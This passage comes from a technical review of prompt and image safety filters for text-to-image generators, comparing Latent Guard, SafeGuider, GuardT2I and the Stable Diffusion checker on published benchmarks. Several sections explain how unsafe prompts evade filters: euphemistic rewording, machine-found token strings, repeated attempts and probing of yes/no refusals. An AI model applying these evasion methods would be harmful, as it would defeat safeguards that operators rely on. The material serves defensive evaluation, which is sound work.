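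The same results give a rough idea of how much the safety checker's list leaves out. Of I2P's seven prompt categories, the sexual category had the lowest share of flagged pictures in both models, at 16% and 30%. The safety checker has no concepts for the other six (self-harm, hate, illegal activity, shocking content, violence and harassment), although some pictures in those categories will also contain nudity.

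### Whether the checker still ships

Newer Stable Diffusion models do not include the safety checker by default. CompVis' repository still offered it in late 2025, with the same weights, concepts and thresholds as when it was first uploaded in 2022.

In Diffusers, whether the checker runs depends on the model. Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, the documentation for version 0.38.0 (2026), still lists the checker as a component of the original Stable Diffusion pipeline, the program that runs all the steps from prompt to picture. The introductory example for version 0.43.0, released in November 2026, still loads Stable Diffusion 1.5, so people who follow it are probably using the 17 concepts from 2022.

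Users of Stable Diffusion 2.1 have to attach the checker themselves, as the Hugging Face forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* explains. The SDXL pipeline leaves it out altogether, according to a reply in another thread there, *SDXL Safety Checker*. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* does not list it among the Stable Diffusion 3 pipeline's components either.

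The checker is easy to add to a newer model because it needs only the finished picture, not the generator's text encoder. The SDXL thread includes about 20 lines of code for this, but by default the code discards the blackened versions and returns the original pictures with a list of which ones the checker flagged. If an operator copies this code without adding a step to hide the flagged pictures, users will see them. The main function in Hugging Face's 2023 version of the checker also leaves the pictures unchanged and returns only the flags.

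## How unsafe prompts get past similarity filters

An evasive prompt gets a low score from a similarity filter but still leads the generator to draw something unsafe. Qi and colleagues divide the known methods into vocabulary substitution, which uses readable wording that avoids explicit terms, and symbol injection, which uses strings found by software that look meaningless but steer the text encoder. Users of either method can also keep trying until a prompt passes, and they can benefit when the filter processes text differently from the generator.

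### Readable wording

A prompt can describe an unsafe scene in many ways without resembling any concept on a filter's list. Even the synonyms in CoPro made raw CLIP similarity less accurate, and people can reword prompts far more heavily than that.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition in which volunteers looked for innocent-looking prompts that produced unsafe pictures. For each prompt, a website showed up to 12 pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Between July and October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 pairs of a prompt and a harmful picture. Five trained raters then judged each pair.

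The volunteers said they had used no particular method for half of the submissions. The words most strongly associated with sexual pictures were mostly artists' names and digital art terms, which a list of sexual concepts would not cover. Other volunteers described something that only looks like the unsafe thing, such as a red substance instead of blood.

Quaye and colleagues ran three text filters on the prompts: a set of five proprietary classifiers, the Perspective API (a service that scores online comments for toxicity) and an open-source classifier trained on Reddit posts. None of them is a simple similarity filter, but they face the same problem of judging a picture from its description. Their results, measured against the raters' judgements of the prompts, were:

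| Text filter | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Five proprietary classifiers | 31% | 16% |
| Perspective API | 1% | 0% |
| Reddit classifier | 61% | 48% |

The Reddit classifier caught twice as many unsafe prompts as the proprietary set but also blocked three times as many safe ones, so it was stricter but no better at distinguishing the two.

On the 805 prompt-image pairs with sexual pictures, the proprietary text classifiers had a recall of 21.4%, while a set of seven proprietary image classifiers reached 99.5%. The text figure covers only the roughly 421 prompts that raters considered unsafe. The text classifiers flagged just 15% of all 805 prompts. A better text classifier might have caught more of the 421, but even trained raters found too little in the other 384 to consider them unsafe, although every one had produced a sexual picture.

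These figures do not measure how often ordinary prompts get past the filters, because volunteers submitted only their successes and the scoring rewarded prompts that raters called safe. One person also contributed 566 of the pairs, so the results partly reflect that person's style.

### Why one image check found 99.5% and another 40%

The open-source Stable Diffusion safety checker flagged only 40% of the pictures in this collection that people judged unsafe. This figure covers every kind of harm, while the 99.5% does not. The proprietary image classifiers flagged 86% of the same pictures. So about 14 of the 60 percentage points between 99.5% and 40% come from the choice of pictures, and the other 46 come from the difference between the classifiers.

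Some of that 46-point difference arises because the proprietary set includes classifiers for several kinds of harm, whereas the safety checker detects only nudity and sex. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern with Ring-A-Bell, a collection of machine-found prompts: 7% of the sexual prompts got past the safety checker, compared with 94% of the violent ones.

But the checker must have missed many sexual pictures too. It flagged about 450 pictures, while at least three of the five raters described 769 as sexual. Even if all of the flagged pictures were among the 769, it missed about 320, or four in ten.

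Quaye and colleagues do not explain these misses, but prompt dilution may account for some of them. The collection may also be skewed, because the image services the volunteers used already had some safety filtering. If any of these services ran the safety checker, the volunteers never saw the pictures it blocked, so the ones it missed are overrepresented. The checker's recall on unfiltered pictures could then be higher than 40%.

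### Machine-found strings

CLIP learned from human-written captions, but its text encoder accepts any sequence of tokens. Almost all possible sequences are gibberish, and CLIP's training doesn't ensure that their embeddings are harmless. In symbol injection, a program searches for a string that means little to a reader but makes the generator draw the unwanted content.

A string that works with one encoder may not work with another. *InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, tested two collections of strings tuned on earlier versions of Stable Diffusion on five newer generators, and used a vision-language model to judge the pictures. Strings from MMA-Diffusion produced pornographic pictures in only 1% to 26% of cases, depending on the generator. Ring-A-Bell strings did so in 45% to 60% of cases, so changing the generator is not a reliable defence.

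The odd appearance of these strings can also help a defender. GuardT2I, an open-source prompt filter, uses a language model to translate the prompt's embedding back into ordinary language. It then checks the translation with a word list and a classifier, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). If the embedding represents a nude figure, the translation should mention one, even if the original string does not.

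### Success rates against existing filters

Qi and colleagues tested five text filters on collections of both kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of sexual prompts that got past each filter. The researchers classify the first three collections as vocabulary substitution and the next three as symbol injection. The last column shows the share of harmless photo captions that each filter blocked in two tests.

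| Filter | META | I2P | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Harmless captions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 97% | 91% | 33% | 30% | 26% | 70% | 1% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 83% | 82% | 19% | 15% | 2% | 35% | 0–2% |
| AWS Comprehend | 86% | 85% | 24% | 13% | 25% | 63% | 1–4% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 38% | 25% | 7% | 3% | 2% | 15% | 29–35% |
| GuardT2I | 26% | 25% | 7% | 18% | 1% | 11% | 48–73% |

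The first three filters are commercial services. Their lowest bypass rate was 2.06%, for sexual Ring-A-Bell strings against Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. The highest was 99.16%, for META prompts on non-sexual subjects such as violence and hate, against OpenAI Moderation. Both services' rates varied widely between prompt sets, as Azure let through 83% of META's sexual prompts and OpenAI let through only about a quarter of the sexual Ring-A-Bell strings.

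On average, every filter let through more of the readable prompts than of the gibberish strings. This may be because many strings still contain recognisable sexual words, as an example in the paper does. Four of the five filters also caught Ring-A-Bell strings more often than MMA-Diffusion strings. If Ring-A-Bell strings contain more words with a plain meaning, that would explain why filters catch them more often and why they still work on newer generators.

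Unlike the other readable collections, SneakyPrompt has rates closer to those of the strings. This may be because it doesn't belong entirely to either class. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang and colleagues describe two versions of SneakyPrompt, one in natural language and one with made-up tokens.

For these filters, "success" means only that the prompt passed. Many prompts that pass would not have produced an unsafe image, especially those from I2P, which produce safe images more often than unsafe ones.

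The two open-source filters look much safer than the commercial services, but they also block far more harmless captions. Li and colleagues removed this advantage by holding every filter to at most 5% false alarms. The share of nudity prompts that the filters missed then rose sharply:

| Collection | NSFW Text Classifier: Qi and colleagues | NSFW Text Classifier: at most 5% false alarms | GuardT2I: Qi and colleagues | GuardT2I: at most 5% false alarms |
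|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 2% | 74% | 1% | 15% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 3% | 54% | 18% | 44% |
| P4D | 15% | 88% | 11% | 52% |
| I2P | 25% | 89% | 25% | 50% |

The differences are approximate because the two teams may have used different selections from each collection. Still, the NSFW Text Classifier's low miss rates seem to have depended largely on blocking about a third of all prompts. In a separate test by Li and colleagues on 1,600 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the NSFW Text Classifier wrongly blocked 38% and GuardT2I wrongly blocked 26% to 33%, depending on the generator.

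### Repeated attempts

These tests used a fixed set of prompts, but a user can change a blocked prompt and try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Real attempts are not independent, so small variations on a prompt that is very unlikely to pass may all fail, while someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 50 attempts.

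A filter that answers only yes or no still gives useful information to someone trying to get past it. Each answer shows which side of the threshold a prompt is on, and Zhang and colleagues point out that someone with enough answers can estimate where the boundary is. Their system therefore blurs the unsafe parts of a picture and returns the rest instead of refusing. This gives a less clear signal, but a visible blur still shows that the system flagged something. An operator can also limit the number of attempts or review accounts with many refusals without changing the filter.

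### Must an evasive prompt stay close to the harmful concept?

Zhang and colleagues base their defence on the idea that evasive prompts keep their "semantic proximity" to harmful concepts, even when they score just below a filter's threshold. They argue that the picture depends on the prompt's embedding, so a prompt that produces a harmful picture should have an embedding close to the harmful concept's. An attacker who moves the embedding far enough away to pass the filter should then lose the harmful picture.

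Prompts altered to get past a filter seem most likely to lose their harmful content when the filter uses the same embeddings as the generator and the attacker starts from an explicitly harmful prompt. Qi and colleagues tested this by attacking their own filter, a trained classifier that uses Stable Diffusion's text encoder, with full knowledge of how it worked. When they optimized only for getting past the filter, 7.3% of the prompts passed, but only 13% of those still produced nudity. When they optimized for both evading the filter and producing nudity, at best 1.84% of prompts did both. Other search methods might do better, particularly since the filter uses only the end-of-sequence (EOS) row of the text embedding.

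An evasive prompt need not be close to any particular word on a filter's list. Raw CLIP similarity, for instance, did no better than guessing on CoPro's adversarial prompts. Qi and colleagues compared groups of prompts using a measure that is 0 when two groups have the same distribution of embeddings. The difference was 0.993 between machine-found strings and harmless prompts, and 1.000 between those strings and readable unsafe prompts. The strings form a recognisable group, separate from other harmful prompts as well as harmless ones, so a classifier trained on examples can learn to detect them.

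A similarity filter can miss an unsafe prompt when the harm is not in the text. A prompt about a red substance should have an embedding close to those of other descriptions of that substance, even if people see blood in the picture. A prompt made up of artistic terms can produce nudity because the generator has learned to associate those terms with it. Moving the embeddings of all such prompts closer to "blood" or "nude" would also catch many prompts that produce harmless pictures. Some volunteers in the competition wrote that a picture should not contain something, and the generator drew it anyway. A similarity filter may catch these prompts because they still name the unwanted content.

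Prompts that are close together in the generator's text encoder may not be close in a different encoder. According to *InGuard*, prompt classifiers often use small language models separate from the generator's text encoder. A generator may therefore respond to wording, or to a language, that its filter handles poorly. Quaye and colleagues cite earlier work in which made-up words combining pieces of several languages got past keyword filters, though the generator could still interpret them.

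The Alibaba team's prompt classifier avoids this mismatch by using the generator's own embeddings. This does not help with visual look-alikes, because the information missing from the prompt is in the image. Among the 111 pairs in *Adversarial Nibbler* where at least two raters identified a look-alike, the proprietary text classifiers had a recall of 34% and the image classifiers 76%.

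## Latent Guard: training an embedding space for blocked concepts

Latent Guard keeps the list of blocked concepts but trains the embeddings it compares. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues designed it to reduce dilution and to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones on the same subject. They trained a small network on top of the generator's text encoder to compute embeddings that place a prompt close to a concept only if the prompt contains that concept.

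Training does not change the text encoder, so the generator draws permitted prompts exactly as before. The added network has 1.3 million parameters and took about 30 minutes to train on one consumer graphics card.

### A separate prompt vector for each concept

A basic similarity filter compares every concept with the same prompt vector. Latent Guard computes a new prompt vector for each concept, and it uses the encoder's output for all of the prompt's tokens. With the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", it works as follows:

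1. The frozen encoder turns the concept and the prompt into two tables with one row per token.
2. Trained layers turn the concept's table into queries *Q*, and the prompt's table into keys *K* and values *V*.
3. The network compares the queries with the keys, which gives each prompt token a weight.
4. It mixes the values according to these weights.

Steps 3 and 4 are the same cross-attention that brings the prompt into the picture during generation, except that the queries now come from the concept:

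*A* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*), *h* = *AV*

Here *d* is the length of each query and key, 128 in the final version. The softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Latent Guard runs 16 of these operations in parallel, each with its own trained layers, and a last layer combines their outputs into the prompt embedding *h*(*p*, *c*). Another layer turns the concept's table into the concept embedding *h*(*c*).

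An invented example shows how this limits dilution. If "murdered" scores 3 in a four-word prompt and the other words score 0, the softmax gives "murdered" a weight of 0.87, compared with 0.25 under a plain average. In a forty-word prompt where the other words all score 0, its weight falls to 0.34, compared with 0.025 under a plain average. A score of 6 would raise it back to 0.91. A long prompt can therefore still dilute a word if its score is too low.

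"A man gets kissed" contains nothing related to murder, but the weights still have to add up to 1, so the network always produces some mixture of the words. Training has to make that mixture land far from the concept. The decision rule is then almost the same as for a basic filter:

block *p* if cos(*h*(*c*), *h*(*p*, *c*)) > τ for at least one concept *c*

An operator can still add a concept without retraining.

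### Training on matched pairs

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues trained the network on 32,528 explicit CoPro prompts and their safe rewrites. Each training step uses 64 different concepts, with one unsafe prompt and one safe rewrite for each. For the concept "murder", training raises its similarity to "a man gets murdered" and lowers its similarity to the other 127 prompts, which are the safe rewrite "a man gets kissed" and both prompts for each of the other 63 concepts.

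The contrastive loss, the quantity that training reduces, has this form for one concept:

loss = −log [exp(*s*⁺/*T*) / (exp(*s*⁺/*T*) + Σ exp(*s*⁻/*T*))]

In the loss, *s*⁺ is the similarity to the matching unsafe prompt, and the sum runs over the similarities *s*⁻ to the other 127 prompts. The temperature *T* is a constant. The loss approaches 0 when *s*⁺ is much larger than every *s*⁻.

Most of the other 126 prompts describe different scenes, so the network could separate them from "a man gets murdered" by topic alone. The matched prompt, "a man gets kissed", differs only in its last word, so the network has to use that word to tell the two apart.

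The researchers tested this by training one version without the safe prompts and another in which a simpler layer replaced cross-attention. The table gives the AUC on CoPro's explicit, synonym and adversarial prompts, first for the 578 concepts used in training and then for 145 unseen ones:

| Version | 578 concepts: explicit | Synonym | Adversarial | 145 unseen: explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
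|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Latent Guard | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| No cross-attention | 0.975 | 0.908 | 0.818 | 0.947 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| No safe prompts | 0.922 | 0.607 | 0.587 | 0.813 | 0.611 | 0.617 |

Most of Latent Guard's improvement over raw CLIP comes from training on safe prompts. Without them, learning to match prompts with concepts raises the AUC on synonyms only from 0.587 to 0.607. Cross-attention makes little difference except on adversarial prompts, where the unsafe content is in 20 unusual tokens among ordinary words.

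When the team plotted the new embeddings, safe and unsafe prompts formed separate regions. The loss comes close to requiring this separation, although the team calls it surprising because it is not an explicit goal of the loss. In each training step, every unsafe prompt has one concept it should match, while a safe prompt has none and is pushed away from all 64 concepts. Placing all safe prompts far from all concepts is therefore an easy way to reduce the loss.

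The concept list improves Latent Guard's accuracy, but a classifier without one comes within about six percentage points. The researchers trained the same architecture to label prompts safe or unsafe without a list. On Unsafe Diffusion, a public set of 1,434 prompts, this classifier reached an accuracy of 0.737, compared with 0.794 for Latent Guard. On I2P mixed with an equal number of photo captions, it reached 0.654, compared with 0.701 for Latent Guard.

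### Accuracy and cost on CoPro

Latent Guard's accuracy barely changed between trained and unseen concepts, although its training included no synonyms or adversarial prompts:

| Filter | 578 concepts: explicit | Synonym | Adversarial | 145 unseen: explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.824 | 0.819 |
| Language model as judge | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.867 | 0.746 | 0.757 | 0.862 |

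A plain word list did slightly better than Latent Guard on explicit prompts about the 145 concepts, scoring 0.895. Latent Guard did far better than both the word list and raw CLIP on synonyms and adversarial prompts.

The language model did better than Latent Guard on adversarial prompts, but it has 7 billion parameters and took 0.383 seconds per prompt. Once the prompt was encoded, Latent Guard needed about 1 millisecond and 13 megabytes of memory to check it against 578 concepts. With lists of up to 3,000 concepts, the slowest setting took around 35 milliseconds.

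Oddly, the language model did better on garbled prompts than on plainly harmful ones, perhaps because it treated gibberish as suspicious in itself. The safe half of each test is similar, so the rise in accuracy from 0.747 to 0.867 means that it caught roughly 24 percentage points more of the adversarial prompts than of the plainly harmful ones. Not every language model has this advantage. *Latent Guard++*, a student project by Chien, Wong and Anantarangsi at Carnegie Mellon University, also used a language model as a judge, which blocked 2% of the safe prompts but only 30% of the adversarial ones.

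The students also ran Latent Guard again with a single fixed threshold. Their accuracies on CoPro match the published ones to within about 0.001, and they report safe and unsafe prompts separately:

| Test set | Safe prompts blocked | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 578 concepts, explicit | 26% | 1% |
| 578 concepts, synonym | 25% | 9% |
| 578 concepts, adversarial | 25% | 9% |
| 145 unseen concepts, explicit | 9% | 17% |
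| 145 unseen concepts, synonym | 9% | 26% |
| 145 unseen concepts, adversarial | 9% | 27% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 75% | 3% |
| I2P and photo captions | 75% | 10% |

The filter therefore makes opposite errors on explicit prompts with trained and unseen concepts, despite nearly equal accuracies of 0.868 and 0.867. It blocks too many safe prompts when using the trained concepts and misses too many unsafe ones when using the unseen concepts. A higher threshold would suit the trained concepts. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.985 allows an accuracy of about 0.94 at the best threshold, well above 0.868.

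Some of these errors come from wrong labels in CoPro. Chien and colleagues found that it labels every prompt containing "hip-hopper" as unsafe, including one about a performer entertaining fans. It also labels as unsafe a prompt about a museum display of historical guns and one about countries condemning genocide. Latent Guard gave all three low scores, which counted as misses. Conversely, one supposedly safe rewrite still mentioned "playful innuendos" in a business meeting, and it got one of the highest scores Chien and colleagues report.

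### Outside CoPro

A filter that blocks three quarters of ordinary photo captions is useless as a product. This may happen because the safe prompts in its training data were mostly cheerful, so it doesn't classify neutral text such as photo captions as safe.

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues avoided the problem in their own tests by choosing a new threshold for each outside dataset. With retuning, accuracy was 0.794 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.701 on I2P with photo captions. The students kept the threshold from CoPro and measured 0.723 and 0.574. About 65% of the prompts in Unsafe Diffusion are unsafe, so a filter that blocked everything would score about 0.65 on that dataset. An operator could also retune the threshold, but would need labelled prompts from the service's own users.

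Retuning does not remove the overlap between safe and unsafe prompts. Li and colleagues, who propose a competing detector, tested Latent Guard on several prompt collections with its false alarm rate limited to 5%. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it caught 52% of the nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell, 56% of those from MMA-Diffusion and 20% of those from I2P. Its average over nudity and violence was 40%, about the same as GuardT2I's. Latent Guard was generally worse than GuardT2I on nudity but better on violence, catching 55% of Ring-A-Bell's violent prompts while GuardT2I caught 25%.

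Latent Guard's results against the same attacks look much better in the original paper. It had an AUC of 0.955 on CoPro prompts whose concepts were replaced using Ring-A-Bell's method. Under the bell-curve assumption, that corresponds to catching about 77% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false alarm rate. The rest of each CoPro prompt resembled the training data, which may explain much of the gap.

None of these attacks is designed to keep Latent Guard's score low. The researchers warn that someone with the released weights could attack the filter directly, but they did not measure how well that would work.

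The paper also used NudeNet and Q16 to count unsafe images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated an image for each prompt that wasn't blocked, and each blocked prompt got a blank image. Latent Guard reduced the share of flagged images from 47% to 3% on Unsafe Diffusion and from 37% to 7% on I2P. A version of the generator retrained to remove nudity reduced it only to 32% and 31%. This comparison favours strict filters, because blocking a harmless prompt also produces a blank image and isn't penalised.

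### Dependence on the list

Shortening the list of concepts hurts accuracy considerably:

| Share of the 578 concepts kept | 100% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion | 0.794 | 0.600 | 0.560 | 0.548 |
| Accuracy on I2P and photo captions | 0.701 | 0.629 | 0.596 | 0.561 |

Part of this drop probably comes from keeping the same threshold. Removing concepts can only lower a prompt's highest score, so a threshold that suited the full list becomes too high for a shorter one. If the threshold had been chosen again for each list, accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion could not have fallen below 0.65, the accuracy of blocking every prompt. The table therefore shows what happens when an operator deletes concepts without adjusting the threshold, which is a realistic mistake.

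On CoPro, shortening the list of blocked concepts reduced accuracy more when the concepts had not been part of training. With only a tenth of the list, accuracy on explicit prompts fell from 0.868 to 0.810 for trained concepts and from 0.867 to 0.620 for unseen ones. List size may explain part of this difference, since a tenth of the 578 trained concepts is about 58, while a tenth of the 145 unseen concepts is only about 15. An operator probably needs a nearly complete list for subjects that training did not cover.

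The filter also depends on its text encoder. The researchers had to retrain it for the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and its accuracy on adversarial prompts about the trained concepts fell from 0.829 to 0.702.

### Scores that cannot be cosines

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues released the code and trained weights in September 2024. Their paper describes the score as a cosine, which cannot exceed 1, but users of the filter report much larger numbers. Chien and colleagues used a threshold of 4.47 and list scores from −1.57 to 13.46. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives the default threshold as 9.0131.

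The released filter must therefore compute something else, perhaps the dot product of the two embeddings without scaling them to length 1, or the cosine divided by the temperature, as in the loss. With *T* = 0.07, a common choice in contrastive training, the divided scores could reach 14.3, and the two thresholds would correspond to cosines of 0.31 and 0.63. The reported scores fit either explanation.

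Dividing every cosine by the same constant leaves the order of the prompts unchanged, so anyone rebuilding the filter from the paper only needs to convert the threshold. An unscaled product also depends on the length of the embeddings, so it could rank prompts differently.

The lower threshold reproduces the published accuracy on CoPro but blocks 75% of photo captions. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the higher threshold blocked 3.8% of the harmless prompts, which they had also built from photo captions, but caught only 37% of the risky ones.

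### Prompts in other varieties of English

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether filters treat the same request differently when someone writes it in a dialect. They took 2,216 risky prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt and 2,400 harmless ones, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five varieties of English. They then ran Latent Guard, the NSFW Text Classifier and OpenAI's moderation service on all versions:

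| Variety of English | Latent Guard: risky blocked | Latent Guard: harmless blocked | NSFW Text Classifier: risky blocked | NSFW Text Classifier: harmless blocked | OpenAI Moderation: risky blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 37% | 3.8% | 72% | 15.6% | 30% |
| African American | 52% | 8.1% | 88% | 32.4% | 27% |
| Chicano | 45% | 2.8% | 76% | 43.8% | 28% |
| Singaporean | 42% | 8.6% | 74% | 21.3% | 29% |
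| Indian | 35% | 1.3% | 69% | 15.7% | 30% |
| Jamaican | 42% | 6.5% | 73% | 8.0% | 25% |

OpenAI's service blocked at most 0.3% of the harmless prompts in any variety. Detection rates in standard English are low partly because over a third of the risky prompts concern logos, cartoon characters or politics, and there is little reason for a filter for violence, hate and sex to block those.

Latent Guard blocked risky prompts more often when they were written in dialect. The paper calls this "over-flagging", although it means the filter missed fewer risky prompts. Dialect speakers are disadvantaged when harmless prompts are blocked, and Latent Guard's false-alarm rate on these more than doubled for African American and Singaporean English. The NSFW Text Classifier was much worse, blocking 44% of harmless prompts in Chicano English.

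Filters might react to any unusual text, so the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until CLIP's embedding had moved as far as it did for the dialect version. Typos slightly lowered the share of risky prompts that Latent Guard blocked, while African American English raised it by 15 percentage points, so the dialect itself had an effect there. On harmless prompts, typos raised Latent Guard's false alarms by 2.5 to 5.2 points. Dialect raised them by at most 1.4 points more than typos did, and three varieties caused fewer false alarms than typos. Latent Guard's false alarms on harmless dialect prompts may therefore come mostly from unfamiliar text in general. For the NSFW Text Classifier, typos barely changed the false alarms, so its 28-point increase for Chicano English is clearly a response to the dialect.

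CoPro's list of concepts may explain some of Latent Guard's response to risky prompts. The language model that wrote the list started from examples that included many slurs, and the list contains a lot of slang. Informal wording could therefore raise a prompt's score even where it adds nothing harmful. The "hip-hopper" labels are an example of this association, but nobody has tested whether it caused the differences in the audit.

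Kim and colleagues had another model translate the rewritten prompts back, and OpenAI's moderation service classified the original and the back-translation the same way in 98.9% of cases. This suggests that the meaning survived, but no native speakers checked the rewritten prompts, so it is unclear whether people would write this way. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also produced about equally unsafe pictures from both versions, so how unsafe the pictures were does not explain the differences in blocking.

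The researchers did not retrain Latent Guard, but they trained a text classifier of the same type as the NSFW Text Classifier using only standard English. Its false-alarm rates on dialect and standard prompts differed by 11 percentage points on average. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the difference fell to about 0.1 points.

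## Classifying the whole prompt embedding: SafeGuider and Disciplined Diffusion

Latent Guard compares a prompt with one concept after another, so it depends on its list containing the right concepts. SafeGuider (2025) and Disciplined Diffusion (2026) instead learn from collections of harmful and harmless prompts, so they can catch a string found by automated search even if it resembles nothing on a list. Both also try to return a usable picture after flagging a prompt, SafeGuider by deleting words from the prompt and Disciplined Diffusion by blurring parts of the picture.

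### Whether unsafe prompts form a group

SafeGuider uses only the EOS row of the text encoder's output, which gathers content from the whole prompt. Before training a classifier, Qi and colleagues checked whether this row differs between harmful and harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were picture captions from the web. For harmful prompts, they used META for vocabulary substitution and MMA-Diffusion for symbol injection.

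They measured distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity of items within each group with the average similarity across the two groups. Substitution prompts were about half as far from the harmless captions (0.496) as injection prompts were (0.993).

The high value for injection is expected, since captions don't look like those strings. The value for substitution is harder to interpret. The scale of MMD depends on how similarity is measured, so 0.496 does not mean that half the prompts are separable. The groups may also differ in style, not just harm. One harmful example in the paper describes two people posing and ends with lighting terms, an artist's name and the name of an art website, a combination that is rare in web captions on any subject.

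### SafeGuider's classifier

The training collection has 19,860 prompts: 9,275 web captions, 8,585 prompts from META and 2,000 from MMA-Diffusion. Qi and colleagues ran each one through Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, kept the EOS row and used about 80% of the rows for training. A three-layer network turns the 768 numbers into a safety score *p* between 0 and 1, and SafeGuider flags a prompt if *p* is 0.5 or lower. Training reduces this loss:

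loss = −(average of log *p* over safe prompts) − (average of log(1 − *p*) over unsafe prompts)

A safe prompt with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while an unsafe prompt with the same score adds 2.30. This is the standard loss for a two-way classifier, with the two groups weighted equally, although the paper describes it as encouraging diverse scores.

The classifier missed 1.34% to 5.48% of the substitution prompts and 0.01% to 1.12% of the injection prompts:

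| Collection | Type | Used in training? | Sexual prompts missed | Other unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| META | Substitution | Yes (other prompts) | 2.05% | 1.34% |
| I2P | Substitution | No | 5.48% | 1.40% |
| SneakyPrompt | Substitution | No | 2.78% | – |
| MMA-Diffusion | Injection | Yes (other prompts) | 1.12% | – |
| Ring-A-Bell | Injection | No | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| P4D | Injection | No | 0.46% | – |

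The 0.01% presumably means zero. The percentages for other filters imply that Ring-A-Bell's sexual set had about 240 prompts, so a single miss would be 0.4%.

The classifier also raised few false alarms, flagging 0.70% of the web captions and 0.15% of photo captions from COCO, a standard collection it was not trained on. The 0.70% figure may include training captions, because the paper lists about 9,000 prompts in that test set, while the held-out fifth would contain fewer than 2,000.

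These results are far better than any older filter's on the same prompts, but they don't show whether the classifier recognises harm or a style of writing. All the harmless test prompts were captions. Some of the web captions contain risky words, such as one about bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones" and one about a medical exercise with gunshot wounds, but no harmless prompts were written in the style of the online art communities where I2P comes from.

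The I2P results suggest that a prompt's style affects whether SafeGuider flags it. SafeGuider flagged about 98% of the I2P prompts, but Liu, Zhang and Long found that 17% of them produced no unsafe picture in ten attempts. If both teams used the full collection, at least 15% of the prompts were flagged even though they produced only safe pictures in those attempts. An operator who wants to block risky intentions may accept this, but someone writing elaborate prompts for harmless digital art might get many false alarms.

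### Deleting words instead of refusing

A refusal is frustrating for someone who wrote a risky prompt by accident, so SafeGuider looks for a safe version of a flagged prompt:

1. It removes each token in turn and scores what remains, which shows how much each token contributes to the low safety score.
2. It ranks the tokens by that effect and starts removing combinations of them.
3. At each stage it keeps the six most promising versions and tries further removals from them, up to a depth of 25. This method is called beam search.
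4. It generates the picture from a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 and a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original EOS row.

For "a bloody knife on a kitchen table", the search might remove only "bloody". The similarity condition is meant to preserve the rest of the request, but 0.5 may be too low. Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 between unrelated captions, although they measured CLIP's final embeddings, which pass through one more layer than the EOS row.

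The search is much slower than the classifier. In the paper's timings, generation took 65 seconds per prompt, the classifier added 0.04 seconds, and running the search on every prompt added about 23 seconds.

It also lets through more nudity than refusing would. On I2P's sexual prompts, the classifier missed only 5.5% of the prompts, but NudeNet still found 17% as many exposed body parts with the full system as without it. On Ring-A-Bell, the classifier missed essentially none, but 18% remained. The search uses the same classifier to determine when a prompt has become safe, and that classifier was not trained on prompts with words missing.

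In *AEGIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) independently tested the full SafeGuider system on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They propose a rival method but ran SafeGuider with its published code and default settings. The table shows the share of pictures a detector marked as unsafe. The look-alike prompts ask for things like red paint instead of blood.

| Prompts | Nudity, no protection | Nudity, SafeGuider | Violence, no protection | Violence, SafeGuider |
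|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 45% | 7% | 13% | 2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 73% | 9% | – | – |
| Ring-A-Bell | 94% | 22% | 49% | 10% |
| Look-alikes | 98% | 37% | 65% | 11% |

The 22% for Ring-A-Bell does not necessarily contradict the original paper. If the classifier again flagged nearly all of these prompts, most of the unsafe pictures came from prompts that SafeGuider had shortened, and an operator could avoid them by refusing flagged prompts instead of shortening them. For the look-alikes, the published figures are not enough to tell whether the classifier missed the prompts or the deletions failed.

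The same test suggests that SafeGuider raises more false alarms than the 0.15% Qi and colleagues found. On 1,000 COCO captions, it lowered the average CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, from 30.85 to 30.27. To cause that drop, SafeGuider would have had to alter about 19 captions, or 1.9%, even if each altered caption lost its entire score. Other differences between the two sets of runs could explain some of the drop.

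### Disciplined Diffusion: neighbours on both sides

A basic similarity filter measures only how close a prompt is to harmful concepts. Disciplined Diffusion, by Zhang and colleagues, also measures how close the prompt is to harmless examples, so a prompt that resembles both can still pass. Espresso applies a similar idea to images, pairing each harmful concept with a harmless one.

The operator first builds a bank of example prompts with category labels such as violence, sexual content or harmless. When a new prompt arrives, the system works as follows:

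1. CLIP's text encoder computes the prompt's embedding, and a small trained network maps it into a new space.
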